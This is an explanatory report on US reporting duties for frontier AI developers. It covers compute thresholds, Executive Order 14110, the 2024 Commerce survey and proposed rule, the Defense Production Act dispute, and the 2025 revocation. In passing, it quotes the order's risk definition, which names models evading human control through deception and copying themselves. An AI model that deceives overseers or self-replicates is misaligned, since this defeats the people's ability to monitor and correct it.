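# US reporting requirements for frontier AI developers after the revocation of Executive Order 14110

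## What a reporting requirement is and how one can end

A reporting requirement is a legal duty to give information to a government. It differs from publication, where a company tells everyone, and from voluntary sharing, where a company tells officials but can stop when it likes. Banks, for example, must report suspicious transfers, and drug makers must report side effects. In October 2023, President Joe Biden extended the idea to artificial intelligence with *Executive Order 14110*, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to make companies developing the most powerful AI models report on their training runs, security and safety tests. President Donald Trump ended the duty in January 2025 by revoking the order.

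The reporting requirement under Executive Order 14110 would have been more likely to survive if Congress had enacted it, because no president can repeal a statute alone. Even so, Congress writes expiry dates into some statutes, agencies leave others unenforced, and a requirement can stay in force long after everyone who knew how to read the reports has left. How long a reporting system lasts depends on the legal instrument that establishes it and how much of the system that instrument covers.

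### Picking out the largest models

A law about the most powerful AI models needs a way to identify them, preferably before they are built. Lawmakers have mostly settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centers, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. Multiplying this weekly figure by the number of chips and the number of weeks they run gives the training compute. The 2023 order set its threshold at 10^26 operations, which would take roughly 10,000 of those chips a year at full speed.

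A line of this sort is a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act has one too, at 10^25, a tenth of the American figure. (Thresholds can also apply to the capacity of a computing cluster, in operations per second, and the 2023 order had one of those as well.)

People worry about what a model can do, but reporting thresholds count the operations used to train it. This is partly because a developer can estimate training compute before a run starts, whereas nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not yet exist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead defines frontier AI by performance, as models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. That is closer to what a regulator cares about, but a company cannot be sure that its model will qualify until the model is finished. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small firms, and the cloud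 companies that rent out chips can check the figure without seeing a developer's secrets. Compute loosely tracks ability too. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well the model predicts data. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed using that prediction score, called pretraining loss, to help set limits on AI development. Replying for the rival company Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

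*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that compute became the standard because officials could measure it and connect it to supply chains, licenses and reports, and that this led to a definition of the frontier based on what goes into a model rather than what it does in the world. Heim and Koessler concede much of this criticism. They call compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy for risks of large-scale societal harm." But they argue that a threshold should serve only as a first filter to determine which developers the government hears from, with closer tests determining what those developers then have to do. This seems the right standard for a reporting requirement, since the developer of a harmless model caught by the filter would only have to do some paperwork.

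A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated for two opposing reasons. As chips get cheaper, more developers cross it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concludes that regulators must either cope with large numbers of models or keep raising the threshold. Meanwhile, better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Developers can also improve a model's performance by using more compute when it answers questions, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds no threshold regime that imposes a duty based on that compute.

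Executive Order 14110 told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, with a threshold of 10^26 operations applying in the meantime. This approach relied on Commerce to keep making the updates. If nobody maintains a threshold, a reporting requirement can lose its effect even though the law hasn't changed.

### Why ask for reports, and why not

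Outsiders learn about a frontier model mostly when its developer chooses to tell them. Anthropic itself makes this complaint in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it voluntarily publishes some internal figures and argues that governments and the public need a better view. A government that knows a large training run is under way has some time to prepare for the resulting model and can ask how well the developer is protecting it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets a more ambitious goal, which is for governments to know of every frontier training run on their territory and have some assurance that it is safe and secure.

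Opponents point to the burden on developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in late 2026 to a proposed safety threshold of 10^25 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks put leading models at around 10^27 and argued that such a low threshold would raise costs for smaller developers and help the rich laboratories. The objection still applies to reporting alone, but less strongly, because reporting costs less than a full set of safety rules.

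The other worry is that the reports could be stolen. The 2023 order called for companies to report who holds a model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model), how the company protects them, and the results of tests on whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. A government office that held these reports from every leading developer would be an attractive target for theft.

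### Who can undo what

An executive order is a president's written direction to federal agencies, and it has no force of its own over private companies. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a guide for members of Congress, that an order has legal effect only if it draws on the president's constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated to the president. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president gather information from industry. The reporting duty therefore depended on both that statute and Biden's decision to use it on AI developers.

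Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, but the statutory power to require reports remained. A later president could therefore require them again without waiting for Congress, provided that the statute is still in force. Any such order must stay within the authority the statute grants. Richards cites a 1996 case in which a federal appeals court struck down an order barring government contracts with employers that permanently replaced lawful strikers.

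An executive order stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, but a successor can revoke it immediately, without consulting anyone, by signing another order. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a small disclosure requirement. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush restored the requirement in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009, each after the White House changed parties.

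An agency that wants a more durable requirement writes a rule. It publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, and then publishes a final rule, which usually takes effect at least 30 days later. The rule binds no one before the final version is published, and a new president can halt work on it on the first day in office, as presidents routinely do. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024) lists moratoria on unfinished rules under Reagan, Clinton, George W. Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden.

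A final rule is much harder to remove. The law treats repeal as a form of rulemaking, so the agency generally has to publish a new proposal, take new comments and issue a new final text. It must also give reasons and address any earlier findings that point the other way. Opponents can then sue, and a court can strike down the repeal as arbitrary. The agency also can't simply suspend the rule indefinitely. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Responses to Midnight Rulemaking* (2025), courts normally treat suspension as a kind of repeal, though an agency can sometimes skip the comment stage if it shows "good cause."

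Congress can cancel a recent rule faster under the Congressional Review Act, through a resolution that both houses pass and the president signs. The agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law authorizes it. Brookings' *What will deregulation look like under the second Trump administration* dates the window for canceling Biden's rules from 16 August 2024, so it would have covered an AI reporting rule that Commerce finished that autumn. Canceling such a rule would arguably have been worse than just revoking the order, because the next president could restore the order without a new law.

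A federal statute changes only when Congress passes another one, which the president must sign unless two thirds of each house vote to override a veto. Congress can give an existing executive order the same protection by writing its terms into law. It did so with several orders imposing sanctions on Russia, and a president who wants to end those sanctions now has to follow the steps in the statute. A final rule would also have prevented a new president from ending the 2023 duty just by signing an order, but it would have offered less protection than a statute because an agency can repeal a rule without Congress.

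California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. A state legislature can repeal its own law, and Congress can override it with a federal one, but a president cannot revoke it. Courts can block both state and federal statutes. Voluntary agreements are the weakest instrument, because a company can normally leave one without following any procedure, and a new administration can stop asking companies to report.

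### The parts of a reporting system

A reporting requirement combines a legal duty, an office to receive the reports, and a penalty for failing to file them on time. The duty sets who must report, what, and when. The office needs staff, secure storage and a budget. Over time it accumulates records, and its staff learn to tell an ordinary report from a strange one. Without the penalty, a company that files late or not at all has little to fear.

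These parts can fail separately. A statute may firmly require reports but provide no money for anyone to read them. When a president revokes a duty, the reports already on file remain, but they go out of date quickly because training compute grows about fourfold a year, according to Heim and Koessler. The records and expertise are probably the hardest part to replace. A new president can quickly restore a duty, but cannot easily obtain the reports that companies never had to write or bring back analysts who have taken other jobs.

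A reporting system can end, or become useless, in at least seven ways:

- Revocation: whoever created the duty cancels it.
- Expiry: the duty, or the statute behind it, reaches its end date under a sunset clause and the legislature does not renew it.
- Non-enforcement: the duty stays on the books, but the government decides not to apply it.
- Narrowing by rule: an agency rewrites its regulations so that fewer companies have to report, or so that they have to report less.
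- Preemption: federal law displaces a state's duty, whether or not it puts another in its place.
- Court ruling: a judge blocks the duty or strikes it down.
- Loss of staff: the people who received and understood the reports leave, and nobody takes over their work.

Revocation is the easiest to notice because a president has to sign a document, while non-enforcement and loss of staff may not produce one. Some cases are mixed, such as when Congress forbids an agency to spend money on enforcing a particular rule. The rule then remains in effect, as the Congressional Research Service points out, but its practical status becomes unclear. Companies still have a legal duty to comply, but officials have no money to enforce it.

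## The 2023 reporting duty, the 2024 survey and the proposed rule

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose the reporting duty under the Defense Production Act (DPA). Commerce sent some companies a mandatory survey in January 2024, and companies answered it. In September, Commerce proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. The rule never took effect because Commerce had not finished it when Trump revoked the order.

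### What section 4.2 required

The duty applied to any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model." Foundation models are large models trained on broad data and usable for many purposes. The order defines a dual-use one as also having at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) and performing well, or being easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer adds safeguards to keep customers from using these abilities. That makes sense if theft is a concern, because someone who has the weights can often remove the safeguards.

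Developers had to tell the government about their current and planned training and how they protected it from tampering. They had to report who owned and who held each model's weights, and how they guarded them. They also had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers and look for dangerous or unintended behavior, and describe the safety measures they had taken.

The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, to write guidance for those tests. Until NIST did so, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and whether a model could copy itself. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run any tests, so a developer that had not tested for these dangers would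 have had no results to report.

Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large enough computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and computing power. A cluster is a group of chips wired together to work on one job. The duty covered cloud companies that train no models themselves. It would also have let officials compare what developers said about their training with a list of the places where such training could happen.

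Until Commerce set its own technical conditions for reporting, these thresholds applied:

- for any model, more than 10^26 operations of training compute;
- for a model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, more than 10^23 operations;
- for a cluster, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data center, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second.

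The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one, and it fits awkwardly with the definition of a dual-use foundation model. A specialized protein model may have fewer than tens of billions of parameters and is hardly "applicable across a wide range of contexts," so under a strict reading of the definition it could cross the threshold without meeting it. Commerce put the problem off in its 2024 proposal by leaving biological models to a separate survey.

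### What the thresholds amount to

Developers measure text data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training program works out how to adjust the model. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs about

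6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations,

which is just under the threshold. With 16.7 trillion tokens it would reach 10^26. A developer slightly over the line could get back under it by leaving out a little data.

The counting method matters this close to the threshold. AI chips perform a multiplication and an addition as one combined step, so a developer who counted steps instead of individual operations would get 4.5 × 10^25 for the same model. The order did not specify which to count, but the proposed rule counted each combined step as two operations.

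The proposed rule also defined training to include fine-tuning, the further training that developers give a model after the main run. If the developer in the example spent another 1.5 × 10^25 operations on fine-tuning, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26. But the proposed rule applied its threshold to a "training run," which it defined as any process by which a model learns from data, so it is unclear whether a developer had to add the stages together.

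A cluster runs below its theoretical maximum speed because its chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% utilization, a cluster at the threshold performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reaches 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The cluster threshold therefore covers facilities that could train a reportable model within about a month. A cluster half that size could do it in two months, and the developer would have had to report the model even though the owner would not have had to report the cluster.

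How many chips this takes depends on numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. Nvidia also advertises a further doubling for "sparsity," a shortcut in which the chip skips numbers that have been set to zero in a fixed pattern. Using Nvidia's published peak speeds, the threshold works out as follows:

| Chip | Arithmetic | Peak operations per second | Chips needed for 10^20 |
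|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 16-bit | 3.12 × 10^14 | about 321,000 |
| H100 | 16-bit | 9.89 × 10^14 | about 101,000 |
| H100 | 8-bit | 1.98 × 10^15 | about 50,500 |
| H100 | 8-bit, with sparsity | 3.96 × 10^15 | about 25,300 |
| B200 | 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^15 | about 22,200 |

The order didn't specify a numerical precision for measuring computing capacity, so an owner of 60,000 H100s was below the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic and above it in 8-bit. The order referred to capacity "for training AI," which might exclude formats that developers don't train in, but developers have been moving to lower precision, so the excluded formats would change over time. The threshold for models doesn't have this problem, because switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic shortens training without changing the number of operations.

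### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

A foreign developer can rent American chips instead of buying them. The order therefore directed Commerce to propose regulations, again within 90 days, requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their service to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The report would identify the customer and the training run. In the meantime, a model met this description if training it took more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster above the 10^20 threshold.

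Foreign resellers of American cloud services could have become an easy way around the reporting requirement, so the plan would have made providers cut off any reseller that did not pass on the same reports. Resellers would also have had to verify their foreign customers' identities and keep records of their names, payment details and internet addresses.

The White House told Congress that this plan was based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives a president wide economic powers during a declared national emergency. The plan relied on an emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015, and it built on an order that Trump signed on the last full day of his first term. Because it did not rest on the DPA, objections to Biden's use of that act did not apply to it.

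*AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that Commerce had drafted a reporting rule for cloud companies by late January 2024. Commerce published the proposal on 29 January and took comments until the end of April. It had not issued a final version when Biden left office in January 2025, so cloud companies had no reports to file under the rule.

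### The survey of January 2024

The 90 days for the DPA duty ran out on 28 January 2024. On 26 January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that administers export controls, issued a mandatory survey. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke at an event at Stanford's Hoover Institution the same day. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), she said the administration was preparing to use the DPA to make companies tell the government about models trained with a great deal of computing power and about their safety tests.

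Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted to know that AI systems were safe before their release. The companies had agreed on categories of safety tests but had no common standard for them, so even honest and complete answers from two developers might have been hard to compare.

The public learned only later that the new requirement took the form of a survey. In January, the White House said only that Commerce was already using its powers to make companies report. In September, Mondaq's legal note *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* inferred from the proposed rule that this reporting had consisted of a single, initial survey. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press statement *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) calls the survey a pilot.

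BIS sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote that major AI developers and providers of computing power had answered. When BIS announced the rule, it did not name the respondents or say how many there were or what they had told it. Thea Kendler, the official in charge of this part of BIS, told a Senate hearing in July 2024 that the DPA let BIS issue "highly confidential and bespoke surveys" (Senate Banking Committee, *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security*, 2026).

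In September BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, a figure that may hint at the survey answers. BIS had survey responses by then, so either the responses left it unsure whether any company had exceeded a threshold, or it chose a range wide enough not to reveal them. BIS also said that the compute threshold was higher than the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use." Officials probably learned more from the survey about plans and security than about finished models above the threshold.

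A survey like this reaches only companies the government already knows to ask, and they answer it only once. The order had called for information "on an ongoing basis," so BIS needed a rule to collect it.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

BIS published its proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September and took comments for a month. The rule would have covered American companies and their foreign branches, universities, citizens and permanent residents, and anyone located in the United States. They would have had to notify BIS, without being asked, if they were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. As Wilson Sonsini pointed out, these triggers were purely technical, so nobody would have had to decide beforehand whether a model was dangerous.

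The notices would be due by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. BIS would reply with questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. If BIS found the answers incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them. It would have seven days to answer any clarifying question, unless it asked for longer. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

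The questions had to cover the three subjects in the order: training activities, model weights and red-team results. BIS added a fourth, "other information" about safety and reliability or about risks to national security, which would have let it ask a developer almost anything. The Federal Register notice attributes all four subjects to section 4.2, but the order lists only the first three.

BIS also changed the definition of a cluster. It dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center, so the rule would have covered an owner who split a cluster between two linked buildings. It raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would probably have exempted ordinary data centers that hold many chips but lack the fast connections needed for large training runs. It also specified that capacity be measured "without sparsity." For the H100, this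 removes the lowest count in the table above but leaves the difference between 50,500 and 101,000 chips, because the draft still did not specify a numerical precision.

BIS expected all of this to take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents. With 15 respondents, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or roughly two working weeks a quarter for one person. Even at $500 an hour, the total would be $2.5 million a year. The estimate may be low, since companies tend to have lawyers check whatever they tell the government, but even several times that amount would be small for companies that can afford such training runs.

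### One training run on this calendar

Suppose BIS had finished the rule in time for 2025. A developer plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations, starting on 1 September, on a rented cluster of exactly 10^20 operations per second. At 40% utilization, the run will take 58 days. The cluster's owner reports the cluster separately.

Training starts in September, so the notice due on 15 January, which covers plans only up to 15 July, does not include the run. The next notice, due on 15 April, covers plans up to 15 October, and the developer emails BIS about the run. BIS sends its questions on 25 April and gets answers by 25 May. On 2 June it finds the answers incomplete and gives the developer until 16 June to fix them. BIS asks a clarifying question on 20 June and gets an answer by 27 June. By the time training starts, officials have known about the run for four and a half months and have had a description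 of its security since the spring, but the rule gives them no power to delay it.

On 15 October the developer reports that training is under way, and it answers a new set of questions by late November. The training run ends in late October. Red-team testing continues into December, and the developer releases the model on 10 December. The final test results come too late for the November answers, and the developer has no fixed duty to send them until BIS asks questions after the notice of 15 January 2026. They could reach BIS in mid-February, two months after the model's release. Buchanan had said that the government wanted to know about safety before release, but the rule set reporting dates by the calendar, regardless of when a model was released.

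If the developer trains nothing else above the threshold, it then confirms this every quarter from April 2026 to October 2027. A frontier developer would rarely go that long without starting another large training run.

Quarterly reporting also leaves a gap for runs that a company plans and finishes between reports. Suppose a company has filed its July notice, then decides in late July on a run of 10^26 operations that starts on 1 August and finishes on 30 August. According to BIS's introduction to the rule, each report also covers the quarter just ended, so the run would appear in the report due on 15 October, six weeks after it finished. But the draft regulation only requires companies to list activities planned for the next six months, so a company that read it literally might never report the run. Few companies could organize training on this scale in a few days, but a duty to report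 before each run begins would have closed the gap.

### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

The dispute concerns section 705 of the DPA. While the act is in force, and for two years afterwards, the president may obtain information from any person, require reports and inspect records, as far as this is "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the act. In 2003 Congress added that this includes gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. Anyone who willfully fails to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but prison is a serious threat to its executives. A court can also order a company to comply.

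The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regularly uses section 705. For example, BIS has used it to survey how much critical American supply chains depend on older types of chips made by Chinese companies.

The government's argument for the AI rule began in much the same way. BIS wrote in the Federal Register that makers of military equipment, sensors and cybersecurity software already build AI into their products, and that more capable models could improve all of these. Officials therefore needed to know, BIS argued, who could make such models, whether the models were reliable enough for military use, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. Officials could ask similar questions about any important supplier. But BIS also argued that adversaries might use the models to develop weapons, so officials had to know about dangerous capabilities to prepare the defense industry for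 them. Much of the safety reporting depends on this last argument, which is the least related to what American industry can supply.

Opponents said the reporting requirements were regulation under another name. At a House hearing in March 2024, printed as the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), the subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace, called the use of the DPA illegal. She argued that the country was not at war and that AI, if it was an emergency at all, was not a temporary one, so the new powers had "no logical sunset." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said at the same hearing that Biden had taken a law meant to encourage production and used it to hold back innovation.

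Both cited a letter to Commerce from the attorneys general of 20 states. The Utah Attorney General, who led the group, summarized its argument that the DPA lets a president order the production of materials for military defense but gives no authority to supervise the development of a new technology. Fox News quoted another passage, in which the states feared that officials who knew who was developing AI could "exert pressure to bend those AI models to the administration's liking." That fear deserves to be taken seriously, but it is not really about the DPA, because a reporting law passed by Congress would give officials the same opportunity.

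The attorneys general's argument about production is weaker than it sounds. Section 705 grants a power to gather information, separate from the powers to direct production, and the government can hardly know what production to encourage without asking companies what they make. If they were right, the legal basis for many of BIS's ordinary surveys would also be in doubt.

Mehra (2025) makes a more careful case in *Executive Orders on AI*, a Mercatus Center policy brief. Mehra accepts that "necessary or appropriate" gives the president a lot of room, but only to serve the purposes of the act, which are mainly to ensure that critical goods are available for national defense. Mehra argues that AI was not in short supply and that the information looked more useful for writing future regulations than for protecting any supply. Mehra cites the 1996 case about employers who replaced strikers for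 the principle that an order needs a clear "nexus" with the aims of the statute that authorizes it. Courts might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which they hesitate to find powers of great economic or political significance in a law unless Congress clearly granted them.

Some of Mehra's argument does not fit section 4.2, which set out the reporting duty. Mehra argues that the duty had little to do with defense, quoting the order on ethical development, labels for AI-generated content and harms such as discrimination. Those passages come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle. Section 4.2 refers to national defense and critical infrastructure, and the tests it lists include ones on biological weapons and software exploits. Mehra also suggests that the cost to companies could be large enough to trigger the major questions doctrine. That seems unlikely given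 BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year, though a court could still have found the order politically significant.

Mehra concedes that courts would probably defer to Trump if he ordered AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. On that view, a president can use the DPA to make AI developers report, as long as the questions are closely related to identifiable threats and the order explains the connection.

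Ongoing reporting was harder for the government to justify. Skadden's *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024), a law firm's note, says that BIS has authority under the DPA to survey industries and that the rule would amend its survey regulations to require continuing periodic reports. Studies normally end, so quarterly reporting with no final date looks more like supervision. BIS anticipated this objection by describing its work as an "ongoing assessment" of the AI industry, and section 705 does mention requiring reports. The January survey seems to have had a firm legal basis, as did, probably, the questions about training plans, clusters and security. The permanent schedule and the open-ended fourth subject would have been easier to challenge.

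Officials did not always defend the legal basis in much detail. When Representative Jay Obernolte challenged it in June 2024, Raimondo pointed to other uses of the DPA, such as for semiconductors, according to *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which opposed the requirement. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives a fuller argument. It describes the act as one of the most important potential tools for governing AI, because it can help secure the hardware, data and talent that AI needs, but adds that the act would work better if Congress updated it. At the March hearing, Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, defended the order by quoting witnesses whom Republicans had invited to an earlier session. The witnesses had praised the order, but some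 had also said that the executive branch could not complete the work without Congress.

No court ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order, and developers had little reason to bring a case. Under section 707 of *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950), nobody is liable for damages or penalties for obeying an order that later turns out to be invalid. Complying was therefore legally safe and fairly cheap, while to challenge the order a company would have had to sue the bureau that also decides which AI chips can be exported.

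### Confidentiality and the Paperwork Reduction Act

Section 705 also bars officials from publishing or disclosing the information a company reports if the company asks for confidential treatment or the president considers the information confidential, unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defense. An official who willfully violates this restriction faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to report. BIS promised to treat everything it received under the AI rule as confidential.

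Keeping the answers confidential made it easier for companies to be frank, but it is also why so little is known about the survey. Outsiders could not check whether the answers were complete or whether anyone in government had used them. If BIS had published even totals, such as the number of planned training runs above 10^26 operations, Congress would have had some idea of what information the requirement was producing when its future came into question.

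A ban on disclosure does not reduce the risk of theft. Mace cited John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who had called such reports a potential "target list" and pointed to the government's poor record of keeping intruders out of its computers. BIS accepted that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. Under its draft, companies would have sent their quarterly notices to an ordinary email address, though BIS left open how they would send the detailed answers.

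The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995 also protects companies, because it lets a person ignore a federal request for information, without penalty, unless the request displays a valid control number from the White House Office of Management and Budget. BIS planned to use a number it already held for surveys of the industrial base rather than seek a new one for the AI reports, because it believed 5,000 more hours would not change its overall estimate of the burden. This would have avoided a separate approval, but it would have put questions about biological weapons and self-replicating software under an approval for surveys mostly about employment, finances and supply chains.

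OMB can approve such collections for at most three years at a time. A White House that disliked the AI reports could have let the OMB control number expire, and companies could then have stopped answering even though the rule had not been repealed.

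## The January 2025 revocation and what it ended

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. It is item (ggg) in the list of Biden's orders and memoranda revoked by Section 2 of Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Trump later put the total at 78 in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The opening statement of purpose in Executive Order 14148 criticizes Biden's policies on diversity, the border and climate change but does not mention AI.

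Trump gave his reasons on 23 January in Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025). Section 5 required his advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order. As far as the law allowed, agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any action the advisers found to be an obstacle to the new policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance." If an agency could not do so immediately, it had to grant every available exemption in the meantime.

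In his order, Trump objects to barriers to innovation and calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas." His objection to bias has little to do with the reporting duty. The closest connection is the draft rule's definition of red-teaming, which lists "discriminatory outputs" among the flaws testers might look for.

The complaint about barriers is more relevant, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already addressed it when it announced its proposed rule in 2024. BIS argued that the information was vital for making AI reliable and secure enough for national defense, and that the country could collect it while still fostering innovation. The duty did not restrict what companies could train or release, and the paperwork was light, so the direct burden on innovation looks small. A more serious worry was that officials would later use the reports to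 write stricter rules, but neither of Trump's orders includes that argument.

### The powers that remained

Commerce's power to demand information under the Defense Production Act (DPA) comes from Executive Order 13603, not the AI order. President Barack Obama delegated the power to Commerce, among others, in that 2012 order, and Commerce passed it on to BIS. Trump left Obama's order in place, and both of his January orders include a standard clause preserving the authority that the law gives to departments.

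BIS could therefore have lawfully sent AI companies another survey the day after the revocation. As before, it would have needed a reason connected to national defense. Its officials would also have had to be willing to send a survey that the new president clearly did not want.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) continued to treat surveys of this kind as part of its job. Its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) lists DPA surveys of the defense industry among the objectives of the division that runs them, though the list does not include reports from AI developers. BIS also asked Congress for $303 million, up from $191 million in 2024, with $106 million of the increase for enforcing export controls.

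The 2015 emergency over cyberattacks, the basis for the plan to have cloud companies report foreign customers, also survived. Trump wrote to the Speaker of the House on 17 March 2025 that the emergency "remains in effect", in a letter the White House sent with the text of the revocation.

### The survey and the unfinished rule

The quarterly reporting requirement was still only a draft when Trump revoked the order, so no one owed BIS regular reports. The revocation prevented those reports from starting and left BIS with survey answers that were already about a year old.

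According to the Federal Register notice, the draft rule would have required companies that had completed the survey to report only what had changed since. Without those updates, officials could not tell which survey answers were still true.

Neither of Trump's January orders mentions the survey or companies' answers. It is unclear whether BIS formally closed the survey or what it did with the information, and a company could have kept sending updates voluntarily without the public knowing. The DPA's confidentiality rules are statutory, so they continued to protect whatever BIS kept.

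It is also unclear whether BIS formally withdrew the proposed rule or just stopped working on it. A withdrawal would normally appear under the rule's identification number, 0694-AJ55, in the Unified Agenda, the government's twice-yearly list of planned regulations. A later administration could start from the old draft, but the draft cites Executive Order 14110 as part of its legal authority and takes most of its questions from the order. BIS would have to write a new justification and would probably be wise to ask for comments again.

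### What the government could no longer expect to receive

The table lists the main information BIS would have had a right to receive under a final rule, and what officials could learn without one.

| Information under the rule | Public or voluntary substitutes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of large training runs up to six months ahead | Company announcements; outside estimates after a model's release | Runs that companies keep quiet, and time to prepare |
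| Location and computing power of large clusters | Building permits, power contracts, company announcements | Exact capacity, and how the machines are linked |
| Who holds a model's weights, and how they guard them | General security policies that companies publish | Specific defenses, which a company would be unwise to publish |
| Red-team results and safety measures | Results that companies publish or share with government testers | Results from companies that do not volunteer |

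Public sources work best for models that already exist. When BIS compared its threshold with the models in use in 2024, it cited Epoch AI's public tracking of large models rather than the survey answers, possibly to avoid revealing confidential information. But no outside researcher can estimate the training compute of a model that a company has not yet announced.

Voluntary sharing also continued, because the government's AI testing body remained after the revocation and could still test models by agreement with their developers. But a company with weak security or alarming test results has the most reason to withhold that information. Voluntary reports also make companies harder to compare, since each can choose what to disclose. The rule would have let BIS require every developer to answer the same questions.

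### Whether finishing the rule would have saved it

If BIS had published a final rule in December 2024, revoking the order would not have repealed the rule, so the new administration would have needed another way to remove it.

Congress could have canceled the rule under the Congressional Review Act, because any final version would have fallen within the act's window for rules issued late in Biden's term. Senators cannot filibuster a resolution under this act, so the Republicans, who controlled both houses in 2025, would not have needed Democratic votes. But Congress has to find time for each resolution before a deadline, and it might not have done so for a reporting rule that affected at most 15 companies.

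If Congress had left the rule alone, BIS could have repealed it only by proposing the repeal, sending it through White House review, taking comments and issuing a final text. BIS had not finished its own 2024 rule after four months, so a repeal could easily have taken most of 2025. BIS would also have had to explain why it no longer believed its 2024 claim that the government needed this information to judge which models were secure enough for defense work.

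The threat of a lawsuit normally forces an agency to take that explanation seriously, but it is hard to see who could have sued here. A plaintiff in federal court has to show an injury. The companies would have been glad to stop reporting, and outsiders would not have lost anything they were entitled to see, because the reports were confidential.

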